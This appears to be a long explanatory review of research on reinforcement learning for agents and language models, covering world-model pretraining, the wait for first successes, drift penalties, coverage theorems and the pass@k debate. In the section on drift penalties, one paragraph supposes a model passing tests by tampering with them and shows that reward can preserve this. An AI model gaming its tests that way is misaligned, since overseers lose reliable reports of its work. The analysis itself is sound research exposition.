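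Without task labels, even the agent with the world model almost never made an iron pickaxe. Prediction training and task labels each helped on their own with stone pickaxes, but the agents needed both to make much progress with iron. During the test, the agents received a fixed list of instructions to collect 10 logs, then craft 20 planks, then make a crafting table, and so on up to diamonds, so the goal they were given included human advice about the order of the steps.

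The last step reverses the usual comparison by holding the world model fixed and adding training on reward. While the agent practiced in imagination, the researchers froze the main network and changed only the small parts that choose actions and estimate values. The iron-pickaxe rate rose from 16.9% to 29.0%, and the agent found its first diamonds, in about 7 of the 1,000 games. It also made its iron pickaxes sooner, after 13.3 minutes on average instead of 17.0. It learned nothing new about how Minecraft works in this phase, so the gain came from using existing knowledge to pursue the reward. This practice was useful only because the world model's predictions were accurate enough to learn from.

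People's goals can get into a world model as well as into a policy. Hafner and his co-authors asked a person to attempt 16 tasks inside several learned simulations of Minecraft. When the player placed a few blocks in one called Oasis, the simulation filled in a large structure that nobody had built. Oasis had apparently learned more about how building projects usually turn out than about what a single key press does. The player completed 5 tasks in Oasis and 14 in Dreamer 4, another of the simulations.

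Dreamer 4's design guards against this problem in two ways. The part that predicts the game doesn't receive the task label, so its forecasts, unlike those of the robot system DreamZero, depend on actions and not on the agent's goal. In the second phase, the researchers also trained this part on ordinary play, because training it on clips that end in success would have made its forecasts too optimistic.

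### Learning without human recordings

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an earlier system in the same family that learned from its own play. DreamerV3 has a world model, a critic that estimates how much reward will follow, and an actor that chooses actions. The world model compresses each image into a short internal description, or representation. Training normally shapes this representation using both errors in reconstructing the image and errors in predicting rewards and values.

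In one study, researchers blocked one kind of error at a time from changing the representation and retrained the agent on 14 varied tasks. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction errors, which are unrelated to the task. Many earlier RL systems had learned their representations from reward and value errors alone. The actor still learned from reward in both versions, so the result doesn't mean that an agent can do without it. It does suggest that agents learn poorly from reward what the world looks like, even when reward is enough for them to learn what to do there.

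DreamerV3 also found diamonds in Minecraft with no human data, so an agent can do this without inheriting human habits. Every trained agent found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, although by then they were still succeeding in only 0.4% of games. With the same reward and number of steps, DreamerV3 reached an average of 9.1 of 12 milestones, while PPO, a standard model-free method, reached 5.1. The two methods differ in more than the world model. The game was easier than the one OpenAI's agents played, because the agent could craft an item with a single command and received its inventory as a list of numbers.

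### Language agents that learn to predict first

Language models start with much more knowledge than a game-playing network, but they can still be bad at predicting what their own commands will do. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), from researchers at Columbia, Microsoft and Dartmouth, tests whether practicing these predictions helps. The two test environments are ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent finds and moves household objects, and τ²-Bench, in which the agent acts as a customer-service representative who talks to a simulated user and calls software tools.

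The researchers let each model attempt the training tasks several times and recorded what followed each action, but not whether the attempt succeeded. The model then had to predict the next observation. On ALFWorld, a separate network converted the predicted text ŝ and the real text s into vectors E(ŝ) and E(s), and the reward was

r = 1 if 1 − cos(E(ŝ), E(s)) < 0.2, and 0 otherwise.

A prediction earned the reward if it meant nearly the same as what happened, even in different words. For the structured output of tools in τ²-Bench, the researchers scored overlap in wording instead. The training method, GRPO, has the model produce a group of answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Some models then went through a second stage of GRPO with a reward for completing tasks. On ALFWorld, these later runs differed only in the model they started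 from.

The table below shows average success rates, in percent, over three runs. The two columns come from different base models, so they can't be compared with each other.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Reward for correct formatting only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Reward for predicting the next observation | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Reward for task success | 81.0 | 38.0 |
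| Prediction first, then task success | 87.9 | 43.7 |

The models in the formatting row serve as a control because they saw the same data for the same amount of training, so neither exposure to the environment nor tidier output explains the gains from prediction. On τ²-Bench, the share of invalid tool calls, such as those with a made-up tool name, fell from 24.9% to 8.8%, though no part of the reward was for making valid calls.

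The gain from prediction training depended on the training that followed it. On ALFWorld, it added 19.6 points by itself but 6.9 points when training on task success followed, and training on task success had by far the larger effect. On τ²-Bench, prediction training alone did about as well as training on task success alone. When the researchers repeated that test with the benchmark's official simulated user and a longer limit on each conversation, prediction training alone scored 45.3. With training on task success added, the score was 46.0, a difference well within the error bars.

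More training on observations doesn't always help. The researchers also used the same data to train models to reproduce the next observation word for word. Success on ALFWorld fell to 2.8%. Training on task success then raised it to 80.4%, no better than training on task success alone. NVIDIA's researchers saw a similar result when they trained a model on a computer's responses as well as the agent's actions. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* attributes the problem to the emphasis on exact wording. The word-for-word model also forgot more, losing about 10 points on a general-knowledge test, compared with 2.4 for the model rewarded for meaning. The base model matters too. The weaker one had done well on ALFWorld but struggled to turn better predictions into better decisions on τ²-Bench.

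### Data from curiosity and from random moves

The language models collected their data while trying to complete the tasks, but Zhao, Scannell and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist World Model Pre-Training for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, used some data collected without any task. For simulated robots that walk and run, they took 10,000 recordings of curiosity-driven agents, which in RL are usually rewarded for reaching situations they can't yet predict. For simulated robot arms, they took 50,000 recordings of agents already trained on the tasks, with noise added to their actions. They removed all rewards from both collections, trained one world model on each, and then used RL to train agents on 72 tasks. With the same limited amount of practice, these agents scored about 35% higher than DreamerV3 starting from scratch.

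That figure is for the full method, which also replays relevant recordings and sometimes hands control to a policy cloned from them. When Zhao and colleagues left out these additions on six of the tasks, the pretrained world model still helped the walking robots, whose data came from curiosity-driven exploration, but it didn't help the robot arms much. The arm recordings covered a narrower range of situations, and much of their value lay in the actions, which a world model alone doesn't copy. This suggests that the purposeful arm recordings were useful mainly as demonstrations, and that the aimless walking recordings were useful for what they taught the world model. The robots and tasks also differed, so this isn't a clean test.

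The cleanest data comes from *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Leslie and colleagues, 2025), which trained small transformers to solve a 2×2×2 Rubik's cube. The cube has about 3.67 million states, all solvable in 11 moves or fewer. One group of models first received scrambled cubes with sequences of random moves and learned to predict the color of all 24 squares after each move. These sequences show how the cube turns but not that the goal is to solve it.

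Every model then learned to copy shortest solutions for half of the training cubes. On the other half, it trained with GRPO, earning a reward of 1 for solving the cube and 0 otherwise. All the models used the same network, solutions and reward, and the researchers trained each version five times. After RL, the models that had learned to predict the cube's state solved more new cubes than those that had only copied solutions, and the advantage was greatest on cubes that needed many moves.

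Another group of models learned to predict states and copy solutions at the same time, so it practiced prediction only on moves that led toward a solved cube. It did better than the models with no prediction training but worse than those that had first learned prediction from random moves. Prediction training evidently helped even when the moves were random, although the two groups also differed in the order of their training.

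Gupta and colleagues checked whether the models used this knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to read the squares' colors from a network's internal activity, and these were more accurate for models that had practiced prediction. They then overwrote the internal record of one cube with that of another, chosen so that no move was good for both. The models with prediction training were more likely to switch to a good move for the substituted cube. Their choices depended on the internal record of the cube, which makes it more plausible that better knowledge caused the better results.

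### How free of goals was the extra data?

The studies can be ranked by how little the extra training could have taught an agent about what to pursue, with the cleanest first.

| Study | Source of the extra training | Purpose behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Random moves of a cube | None |
| Zhao and colleagues, walking robots | Curious agents | Finding something new |
| *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* | The model's own attempts, without success labels | Completing the training tasks |
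| Zhao and colleagues, robot arms | Noisy recordings of trained agents | Completing the same tasks that came later |
| Hafner and colleagues, Dreamer 4 | Predicting human play | Human goals, which the comparison agents also copied |
| Baker and colleagues, VPT | Copying human play | Human goals, which the agent with random weights never saw |

The DreamerV3 experiment doesn't fit in the table because it added no data. It changed only which errors trained the representation, and both versions gathered their experience while pursuing the reward.

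VPT has the most dramatic result, but it is the comparison where we can be least sure that only knowledge changed. The cleaner comparisons still show a benefit, though it is usually smaller where they give figures. For example, prediction added 6 or 7 points for language agents that also trained on task success. Some of the benefit could also come from extra training of any kind, which only the study of language agents tested for directly. The cube models that began with random moves, for instance, had trained for longer.

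A Rubik's Cube is unusually easy to learn about without pursuing a goal, because random turns can reach every state. In Minecraft, someone has to try to get wood before there is any data on what it can do. So the richer the environment, the harder it is to collect knowledge about it that isn't shaped by anyone's goals.

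## Why does prior knowledge make learning from reward so much easier?

The Minecraft agent that started from random weights learned almost nothing because it had almost no successes for the reward to reinforce. The less likely an agent is to succeed before training begins, the longer it takes to reach its first success.

### Waiting for the first success

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The first success then takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 100 attempts if p = 0.01 and a billion if p is one in a billion. Most RL for language models uses a policy-gradient method, which in its simplest form changes the network's weights w after each attempt by

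Δw = η · A · ∇ log π(y|x).

Here y is the model's response to the prompt x, η is a learning rate, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in weights that would make this response more likely. A is the advantage, which in GRPO depends on how far an attempt's reward is above or below its group's average. If every attempt in a group fails, every advantage is 0 and the weights don't change. With groups of 8 and p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%, so roughly 12 groups in 13 produce no change. With p = 0.2, 83% of groups contain a success. Each success also raises p, so learning tends to speed up once it begins.

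*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi et al., 2026) tested this by varying p. Models earned a reward only if their output contained the whole of one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced the line in about 3.5% of attempts, made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. Because these models differ in more than their starting rates, the paper also used supervised training to change the rate within a model. Models that had practiced the line quickly reached the maximum reward, and models trained to avoid it learned nothing.

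A model that can do every part of a task may still fail to learn the whole task from reward. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught three small language models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but in 64 attempts at each of 150 new problems that combined the two, they never succeeded. After RL, two of the three models still solved none. Qu then gave fresh copies of these two models 100 examples of combined operations before RL. Their success rates rose to 4.6% and 6.4%, and RL raised them to 31% and 45%.

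The third model, Gemma-3-1B, improved to 48% without any such examples. It had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, so its success rate could have been as low as one in about 20,000 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for learning to start, and what the model learned from them carried over to other problems.

### How far a penalized policy can move

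Developers of language models often use a drift penalty like the one in the Minecraft experiments. Let π₀ be the base model's policy, π the policy in training and β the strength of the penalty. The usual objective is to maximize

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π, π₀),

which, written out, is the sum over all responses of

π(y) · [ r(y) − β log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) ].

To find the best policy, multiply each response's base probability by exp(r(y)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

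π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Rearranging this gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting that into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β · KL(π, π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the optimum. (OpenAI's Minecraft penalty had the two policies in the opposite order, which gives a different optimum.)

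Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* that a rare response can overtake a common one only if its advantage in reward, divided by β, makes up for its lower starting probability. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the optimum multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

| Success rate of the base model | Success rate of the optimal policy |
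|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.69 |
| 1 in a million | 0.02 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00002 |

The reward and the penalty are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the base model.

Weakening the penalty removes only one of the obstacles. With β = 0.04, the optimal policy for the one-in-a-billion task succeeds about 98.6% of the time, but training would still need around a billion attempts to produce its first success.

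The formula also implies that the optimal policy gets its mix of honest and dishonest successes from the base model. All successful responses earn the same reward, so their probabilities grow by the same factor and keep the same proportions. Suppose that when a base model gets a program's tests to pass, it does so by fixing the bug nine times in ten and by tampering with the tests one time in ten. If the reward depends only on the tests passing, the optimal policy will succeed much more often but still tamper in a tenth of its successes. Real training can drift away from these proportions.

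### Counting the bits

A pass-or-fail result that comes out as a pass with probability p carries, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

of information. That is 1 bit when p = 0.5, but only about 0.08 bits when p = 0.01, because one more failure is hardly news.

If the base model succeeds with probability p, making success nearly certain takes log₂(1/p) bits to single out the successful responses from everything else it might do. That is about 6.6 bits when p = 0.01 and 30 bits when p is one in a billion. Random play in Minecraft breaks a log with probability about (1/2)⁶⁰, so learning to break one reliably from that starting point takes about 60 bits. When p is low, the agent needs more bits and gets fewer from each attempt. A recording of someone breaking a log supplies the missing bits all at once, so a demonstration can replace an enormous number of attempts.

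The same count explains where the success rates in the table fall off. Making success certain, while keeping the relative probabilities of successful responses unchanged, incurs a penalty of β ln(1/p). A reward of 1 exceeds this penalty only if the change takes fewer than 1/(β ln 2) bits, which is about 14.4 bits when β = 0.1. The reward therefore exceeds the penalty for a change of 6.6 bits but not for one of 30 bits.

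Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company of that name, derives a more careful limit on what one episode can teach. A policy-gradient update is the advantage A multiplied by a direction in weight space. Given the attempt and the current network, that direction would be the same under any reward function. Everything the update reveals about the reward function R must therefore come through A:

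I(update; R | history) ≤ H(A).

The left side, the mutual information, measures how much the update reduces uncertainty about R, given the training so far. If A can take B different values, the limit is log₂ B bits, however long the episode is. If the starting policy never earns a reward, A is always 0 and so is the limit.

In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 math problems. At one bit per attempt, the run could supply at most 320,000 bits. The researchers therefore expected that a small add-on to the network would be enough to store what the model learned from RL. Training an add-on of about 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion parameters of the original model.

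### Why so few bits can matter

Reward can have a large effect on behavior even though pretraining on trillions of words supplies vastly more bits. Telling a strong chess program to lose instead of win takes one bit and changes the result of nearly every game. A few bits can also be enough to select something complex that already exists, just as a shelf mark of a few characters picks out a whole book if the library already owns it.

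*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, applies this reasoning to training. Pretraining corrects the model on every token, but most of those corrections have little to do with whether a task succeeds. A reward carries far fewer bits, but all of them concern success if the reward measures what its designers want. The essay also notes that RL works better than supervised training on a model's own successful attempts, even though supervised training gives feedback on every token and should work much better if only the number of bits mattered.

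Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small a change to a model can be and still improve its reasoning. They trained a Qwen model with 7.6 billion parameters on math problems, but allowed RL to adjust only 13 numbers, totaling 208 bits. These numbers set the strength of fixed changes to the model's existing weights. The trained model averaged 50.1% on six math benchmarks. Earlier work had reported 40.3% for the same model without this training and 55.2% after RL on all its parameters. In a separate test on grade-school problems, adjusting 13 numbers raised the model's score from 76% to 91% with RL and to 83% with supervised training.

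Those 208 bits were useful only because of what the other parameters already contained. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models to do well on the grade-school problems, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar examples in pretraining.

### What the coverage theorems prove

Coverage is the probability a model gives to successful behavior before it is trained with reward. Several recent theorems make the 1/p argument precise, though each relies on simplifying assumptions.

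Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, studied language models in which training adjusts only the final layer. They assume that each prompt has one correct response and that some setting of this layer would favor each correct token over the alternatives by at least a margin γ. If the base model gives the correct response probability α, a policy-gradient method can raise that to 1 − ε after about

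(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

evaluations of the reward, ignoring logarithmic factors. The term 1/α reflects the wait for a success. When the base model does little better than guessing, the number of evaluations can grow exponentially with the length of the response.

Could a cleverer algorithm avoid the wait? In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi define a coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between a response's probability under the optimal penalized policy and under the base model:

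C = max π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x).

In the earlier example with p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, C is about 0.995/0.01, or about 100. In the worst case, any algorithm must provably draw at least about C samples from the model, up to a ceiling set by the strength of the penalty. An algorithm can avoid this only by checking the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is infeasible when there are exponentially many.

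The proof uses a case where one good response is hidden among many others and is rare under the base model. It assumes that the algorithm can learn about the model only by sampling from it or from reweighted versions of it. It also assumes that the optimal policy is the base model reweighted by a function of known form, the exponential of a weighted sum of features, and that there are enough features.

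This limit applies to the number of samples, and therefore to computing time, but not to the number of rewards the algorithm must request. Foster and colleagues' algorithm, SpannerSampling, generates many responses and, in its first phase, requests rewards only for those that differ enough from the ones it has already scored. The number of rewards it needs doesn't depend on coverage. This matters when a reward requires a human judgment or a slow experiment.

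Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask how pretraining produces coverage in the first place. They measure it by drawing responses from the training data's distribution, π_D, and asking how often the trained model, π̂, makes them at least N times less likely than the data does:

Cov_N = P[ π_D(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ].

Lower values are better. If a correct answer has probability 0.2 in the data and 0.001 under the model, the ratio is 200, so the answer counts as missing at N = 100 but not at N = 1,000. In best-of-N sampling, a model produces N responses and a scorer picks the best. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for this method to succeed. For RL methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

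Their main theorem is that next-token prediction can improve coverage faster than it improves cross-entropy, the usual measure of pretraining loss. Cross-entropy is more sensitive to rare responses. If a response makes up 0.1% of the data but never appears in the training sample, a model might give it probability zero. The model's expected loss is then infinite, but its coverage score worsens by only 0.001.

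The theorem assumes that some model of the kind being trained could match the data distribution exactly, and it describes the model that best fits the training sample, which practical training may not find. The theorem is also useful for a task only if the data includes successful responses reasonably often. In a graph-reasoning experiment, coverage sometimes got worse while the model's fit to the data kept improving, so a better next-token predictor isn't always a better starting point for RL.

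### Ways around the wait

The 1/p argument assumes that reward comes only at the end of an attempt, that all problems are equally hard, and that the agent draws its attempts from its current policy. Relaxing any of these assumptions can make a very unlikely success reachable.

Suppose each of the 60 button presses needed to break a log earned its own reward, and the agent could retry a press on the spot. Random pressing would then take about 2 tries per press, or 120 in all, instead of around 10¹⁸ attempts. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove a similar reduction for language models when a reward checks every token. The number of evaluations then grows in proportion to the response's length instead of exponentially. Clay and colleagues rewarded outputs for needing fewer edits to match the film quotation, and found that models could learn it even when they had almost no chance of producing it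 at first.

But writing such a reward requires knowing a good deal about the solution. Clay and colleagues calculated one reward from the target line, and for a math problem they had a judge give credit for five known parts of the correct solution. In both cases, the designer's knowledge of the answer made up for what the model didn't know.

Partial credit doesn't always work either. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a graph-search task that their base model never solved. They tried denser rewards, incentives for varied answers, and better ways of crediting individual steps, but none of these got training started. Training started working when they added easier problems to the training set, without changing the RL algorithm. Success on the easy problems presumably raised the model's chances on the hard ones, so training depended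 at first on the model's chance of solving the easiest problems.

Search and exploration bonuses change which attempts the agent makes. For example, an agent might face a row of 60 rooms, each with two doors, where one door leads to the next room and the other ends the attempt. If it chooses at random, it gets through with probability (1/2)⁶⁰ on any given attempt. If it remembers the doors it has tried and earns a bonus for reaching new rooms, it can rule out one wrong door with each failure and get through in at most 61 attempts. This works because there are few rooms and the agent can tell them apart.

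A language model has far too many possible responses to explore this way. Foster and colleagues' lower bound still applies to algorithms with exploration bonuses, so a bonus can reduce the number of rewards needed but can't remove the need for coverage when samples are limited. They also show that an algorithm can do better by returning to partial responses and exploring from there. The amount of work then depends on the coverage of each token, where the ratio may be only 2 even if the ratio for a 60-token response is 2⁶⁰. The algorithm requires the optimal policy to have a suitable token-by-token form, and they present it as a proof of concept.

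The agent in the rooms also learned from attempts that earned no task reward, because it saw where a door led each time. Thinking Machines notes that its estimate of one bit per episode may apply only to policy-gradient methods, since an agent that learns to predict its observations could get much more information from each episode. Such an agent can improve its world model, and so its chance of success, before it has any success to reinforce.

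## Does RL teach language models new abilities or bring out old ones?

If reward can only reinforce what a language model already does occasionally, RL may teach it little that is new. Training would make the model more reliable, but it could have solved any problem it solved afterwards before training too, given enough tries. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly over a measure called pass@k.

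### Counting attempts with pass@k

pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In practice p is unknown, so researchers draw a larger number of attempts n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no success. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts succeed and k = 5. Then 56 of the 252 possible sets contain no success, and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into the simpler formula would give 0.67, and on average that shortcut comes out too low. A benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all the problems.

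Which of two models scores higher on pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, can depend on k. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time, and RL turns it into a model that solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Training has raised pass@1 from 5% to 54% but lowered pass@100 from 99% to 60%.

### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. It compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RL on math, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. The table shows one 7-billion-parameter model's scores, in percent, as it trained on math problems.

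| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The losses at 256 attempts are small next to the gains at one attempt, but they grow steadily. Comparing which problems each model solved shows a similar pattern. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME math competition, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On about 50 programming problems, an RL-trained model solved one that its base model did not and failed four that its base model solved.

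Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, even though such a penalty might be expected to preserve the variety of the model's answers. By contrast, a model trained to imitate worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its own base model at both small and large k.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RL can achieve. RL programs have learned from scratch to play Go better than any person, but a language model relies on pretraining for its first successes. Pretraining also means the model rarely tries anything far from what it already does.

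Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, took 29 grade-school math problems that a small Qwen model answered incorrectly before RL but correctly after it. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the pre-RL model solved all 29 at least once. But the researchers had classified the problems by a single answer to each, produced by always choosing the likeliest next token. The pre-RL model could already solve these problems fairly often, getting 23.5% of attempts right with ordinary random sampling.

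The same researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to examine what RL had changed inside a related model. They found that RL had mostly strengthened features tied to layout, such as breaks between steps and the edges of formulas. Artificially adding these features to the base model raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after RL. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less, so a large part of the early gain came from putting answers where the grader could find them. After another 2,000 training steps, though, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the longer run had improved more than layout.

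### Rewards at random

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Llama and OLMo2 models, by contrast, improved little or got worse, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards.

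*Spurious Rewards* traces the effect of random rewards to clipping, a detail of GRPO. Without it, random rewards should have no net effect, since they push each response up as often as down. To keep updates small, GRPO stops pushing a token once its probability has changed by more than a fixed proportion, say 20%. A token with probability 0.02 can then rise only to 0.024. For a token with probability 0.9, a 20% rise would go past 1, so the upper limit never applies, but downward pushes still stop at 0.72. Random pushes therefore tend to make likely tokens even more likely. In Qwen, they strengthened a tendency, learned in pretraining, to reason in the style of computer code, which evidently helped on these problems.

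Critics suspect that Qwen had seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same difference between Qwen and Llama. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, a Qwen model could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, and a Llama model in 3.8%. On a new benchmark that neither model could have memorized, only correct rewards gave steady gains.

The researchers also think the base model's starting score was too low because the format of the test prompts didn't suit it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar complaint about several RL papers, including this one, after comparing the papers' starting scores with official or standardized ones. A model can then appear to improve simply by getting used to the format.

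Neither explanation has settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that its training problems don't appear among Qwen's listed sources, and suggests that clipping mainly changes how varied a model's responses are. *Checking the Checkers* also describes a third view, that clipping is too weak to matter and that stronger models benefit from random rewards regardless of model family.

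*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes it unlikely that the quality of the rewarded responses alone determines the outcome of RL. The experiment used two versions of the same OLMo-2 model, one from the end of pretraining on about 3.9 trillion tokens and one trained on 5 billion more. Both learned from the same stored responses with the same random rewards, yet the outcomes differed. The difference must have come from how the extra 5 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the total, had changed the model.

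Random rewards could account for about 21 of the 29 points that Qwen gained from correct rewards on MATH-500. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a competition newer than the Qwen model. So a higher score after RL isn't enough to show that the reward taught the model anything.

Pretraining can also supply habits that make a model easier to improve. Qu describes work by Gandhi and colleagues (2025) on four such habits: checking results, backtracking from dead ends, setting subgoals, and reasoning backward from the desired answer. Models that initially lacked them improved less from the same RL. A model that had stopped improving responded much better to RL after further pretraining on text rich in such reasoning. These habits are ways of finding a solution, so a model can have them without being able to solve the problem yet.

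### New combinations of known skills

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that RL can teach new skills by combining old ones. They taught a model what individual functions do to a string of text, then used RL to reward it for predicting what two functions would do in sequence. The model could then predict the results of combinations it had never seen, including chains of more than two functions. This skill carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these results.

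But Yuan and colleagues report that a model trained with RL only on single functions became very good at them and still failed to combine them. This may explain why *OMEGA* (2025), a study of math skills, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. After RL, its models scored above 69% on many individual skills, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed two skills together, which the training set had deliberately left out. Accuracy on problems that called for an unfamiliar strategy also stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that training on separate skills carried over less well to combined tasks than training on combined tasks did to the separate skills.

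The results in *Select and Improve* (2026) are harder to reconcile with those of Yuan and colleagues. Its models did receive RL on combined problems, chains of three to five algebra questions in which each answer feeds into the next. RL helped only if earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains, even though models trained without them could answer the separate questions. Two of the three models in Qu's experiments on five-digit strings, described earlier, showed the same pattern. A plausible reason is that Yuan's models sometimes got a combination right before RL, while the models that failed to improve almost never did.

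*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* offers the closest look at how new combinations arise. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) invented a small language of rewriting rules, such as "replace dff with b", and pretrained a network from scratch on single rewriting steps. The network then had to reduce a long string to one symbol, with a reward of 1 for the right symbol and 0 otherwise. The researchers made the harder problems too long to solve one rule at a time within the limit of 256 tokens.

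On the two hardest levels, which were harder than anything in the RL training, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that merge several steps into one. For example, two rules turn *ae* into *c* and *bc* into *a*, so the trained model replaced *bae* with *a* directly. These shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single steps at about 12,500, so a shorter experiment might have missed them.

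Reward could teach solutions that had never appeared because the easier training problems could be solved in a single step. The network therefore earned rewards on them from the start, and the shortcuts it learned there also worked on harder problems. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared RL with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model copies its own successful attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but leveled off, because it copied everything in a successful attempt, including invalid steps that happened to do no harm.

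GRPO also learns from failures. Suppose a group of G attempts contains n successes, and some feature, such as a particular shortcut, appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up the advantages shows that the push toward the feature is proportional to

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n),

the feature's share among successes minus its share among failures. If an invalid step appears in one of two successes and five of six failures, the result is 0.50 − 0.83 = −0.33, and GRPO discourages the step. Rejection fine-tuning would have the model copy it.

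Abdulsalam and colleagues obtained a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. After RL, the model could find short valid solutions in 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before RL. The shortcuts also worked with new variables and on a kind of simplification that training had never required.

### Agents that search for information

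A language-model agent can look things up between steps, which gives it more ways to succeed than a model answering from memory. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends pass@k to PASS@(k,T), the probability of at least one success in k attempts with up to T rounds of interaction per attempt. A question like "What is the nationality of the director of this film?" takes two searches, and the agent can't write the second until the first has returned the director's name. If T is 1, more attempts don't help unless the agent already knows part of the answer.

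The researchers started from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy with GRPO on 200 questions and another to imitate model solutions to the same questions. They then gave each version 64 attempts at each of 100 problems per type, with up to five searches per attempt. The table shows how many problems each version solved at least once.

| Type of problem | Base model | Imitation | RL |
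|---|---|---|---|
| Math, no searching, not in the training set | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

With one attempt at the chained questions, the base model scored slightly higher than the RL agent, 36.3% to 33.5%. With more attempts, the RL agent took the lead, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite trend. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do.

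The differences are too small to support strong conclusions. The RL agent solved five chained questions that the base model didn't and missed one that the base model solved. If six such differences fell either way by chance, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time. A version of the agent saved 150 steps before the end of training solved 78 questions, compared with 81 for the final version. On the math problems, where neither kind of training should have mattered, the imitation-trained model gained five problems, more than the RL agent's net gain of four on chained questions. The contrast between RL and imitation is stronger, at 9 questions to 1, but it rests on one training run for each method. The imitation data also followed a fixed template, which helps explain why that model tried far fewer different searches.

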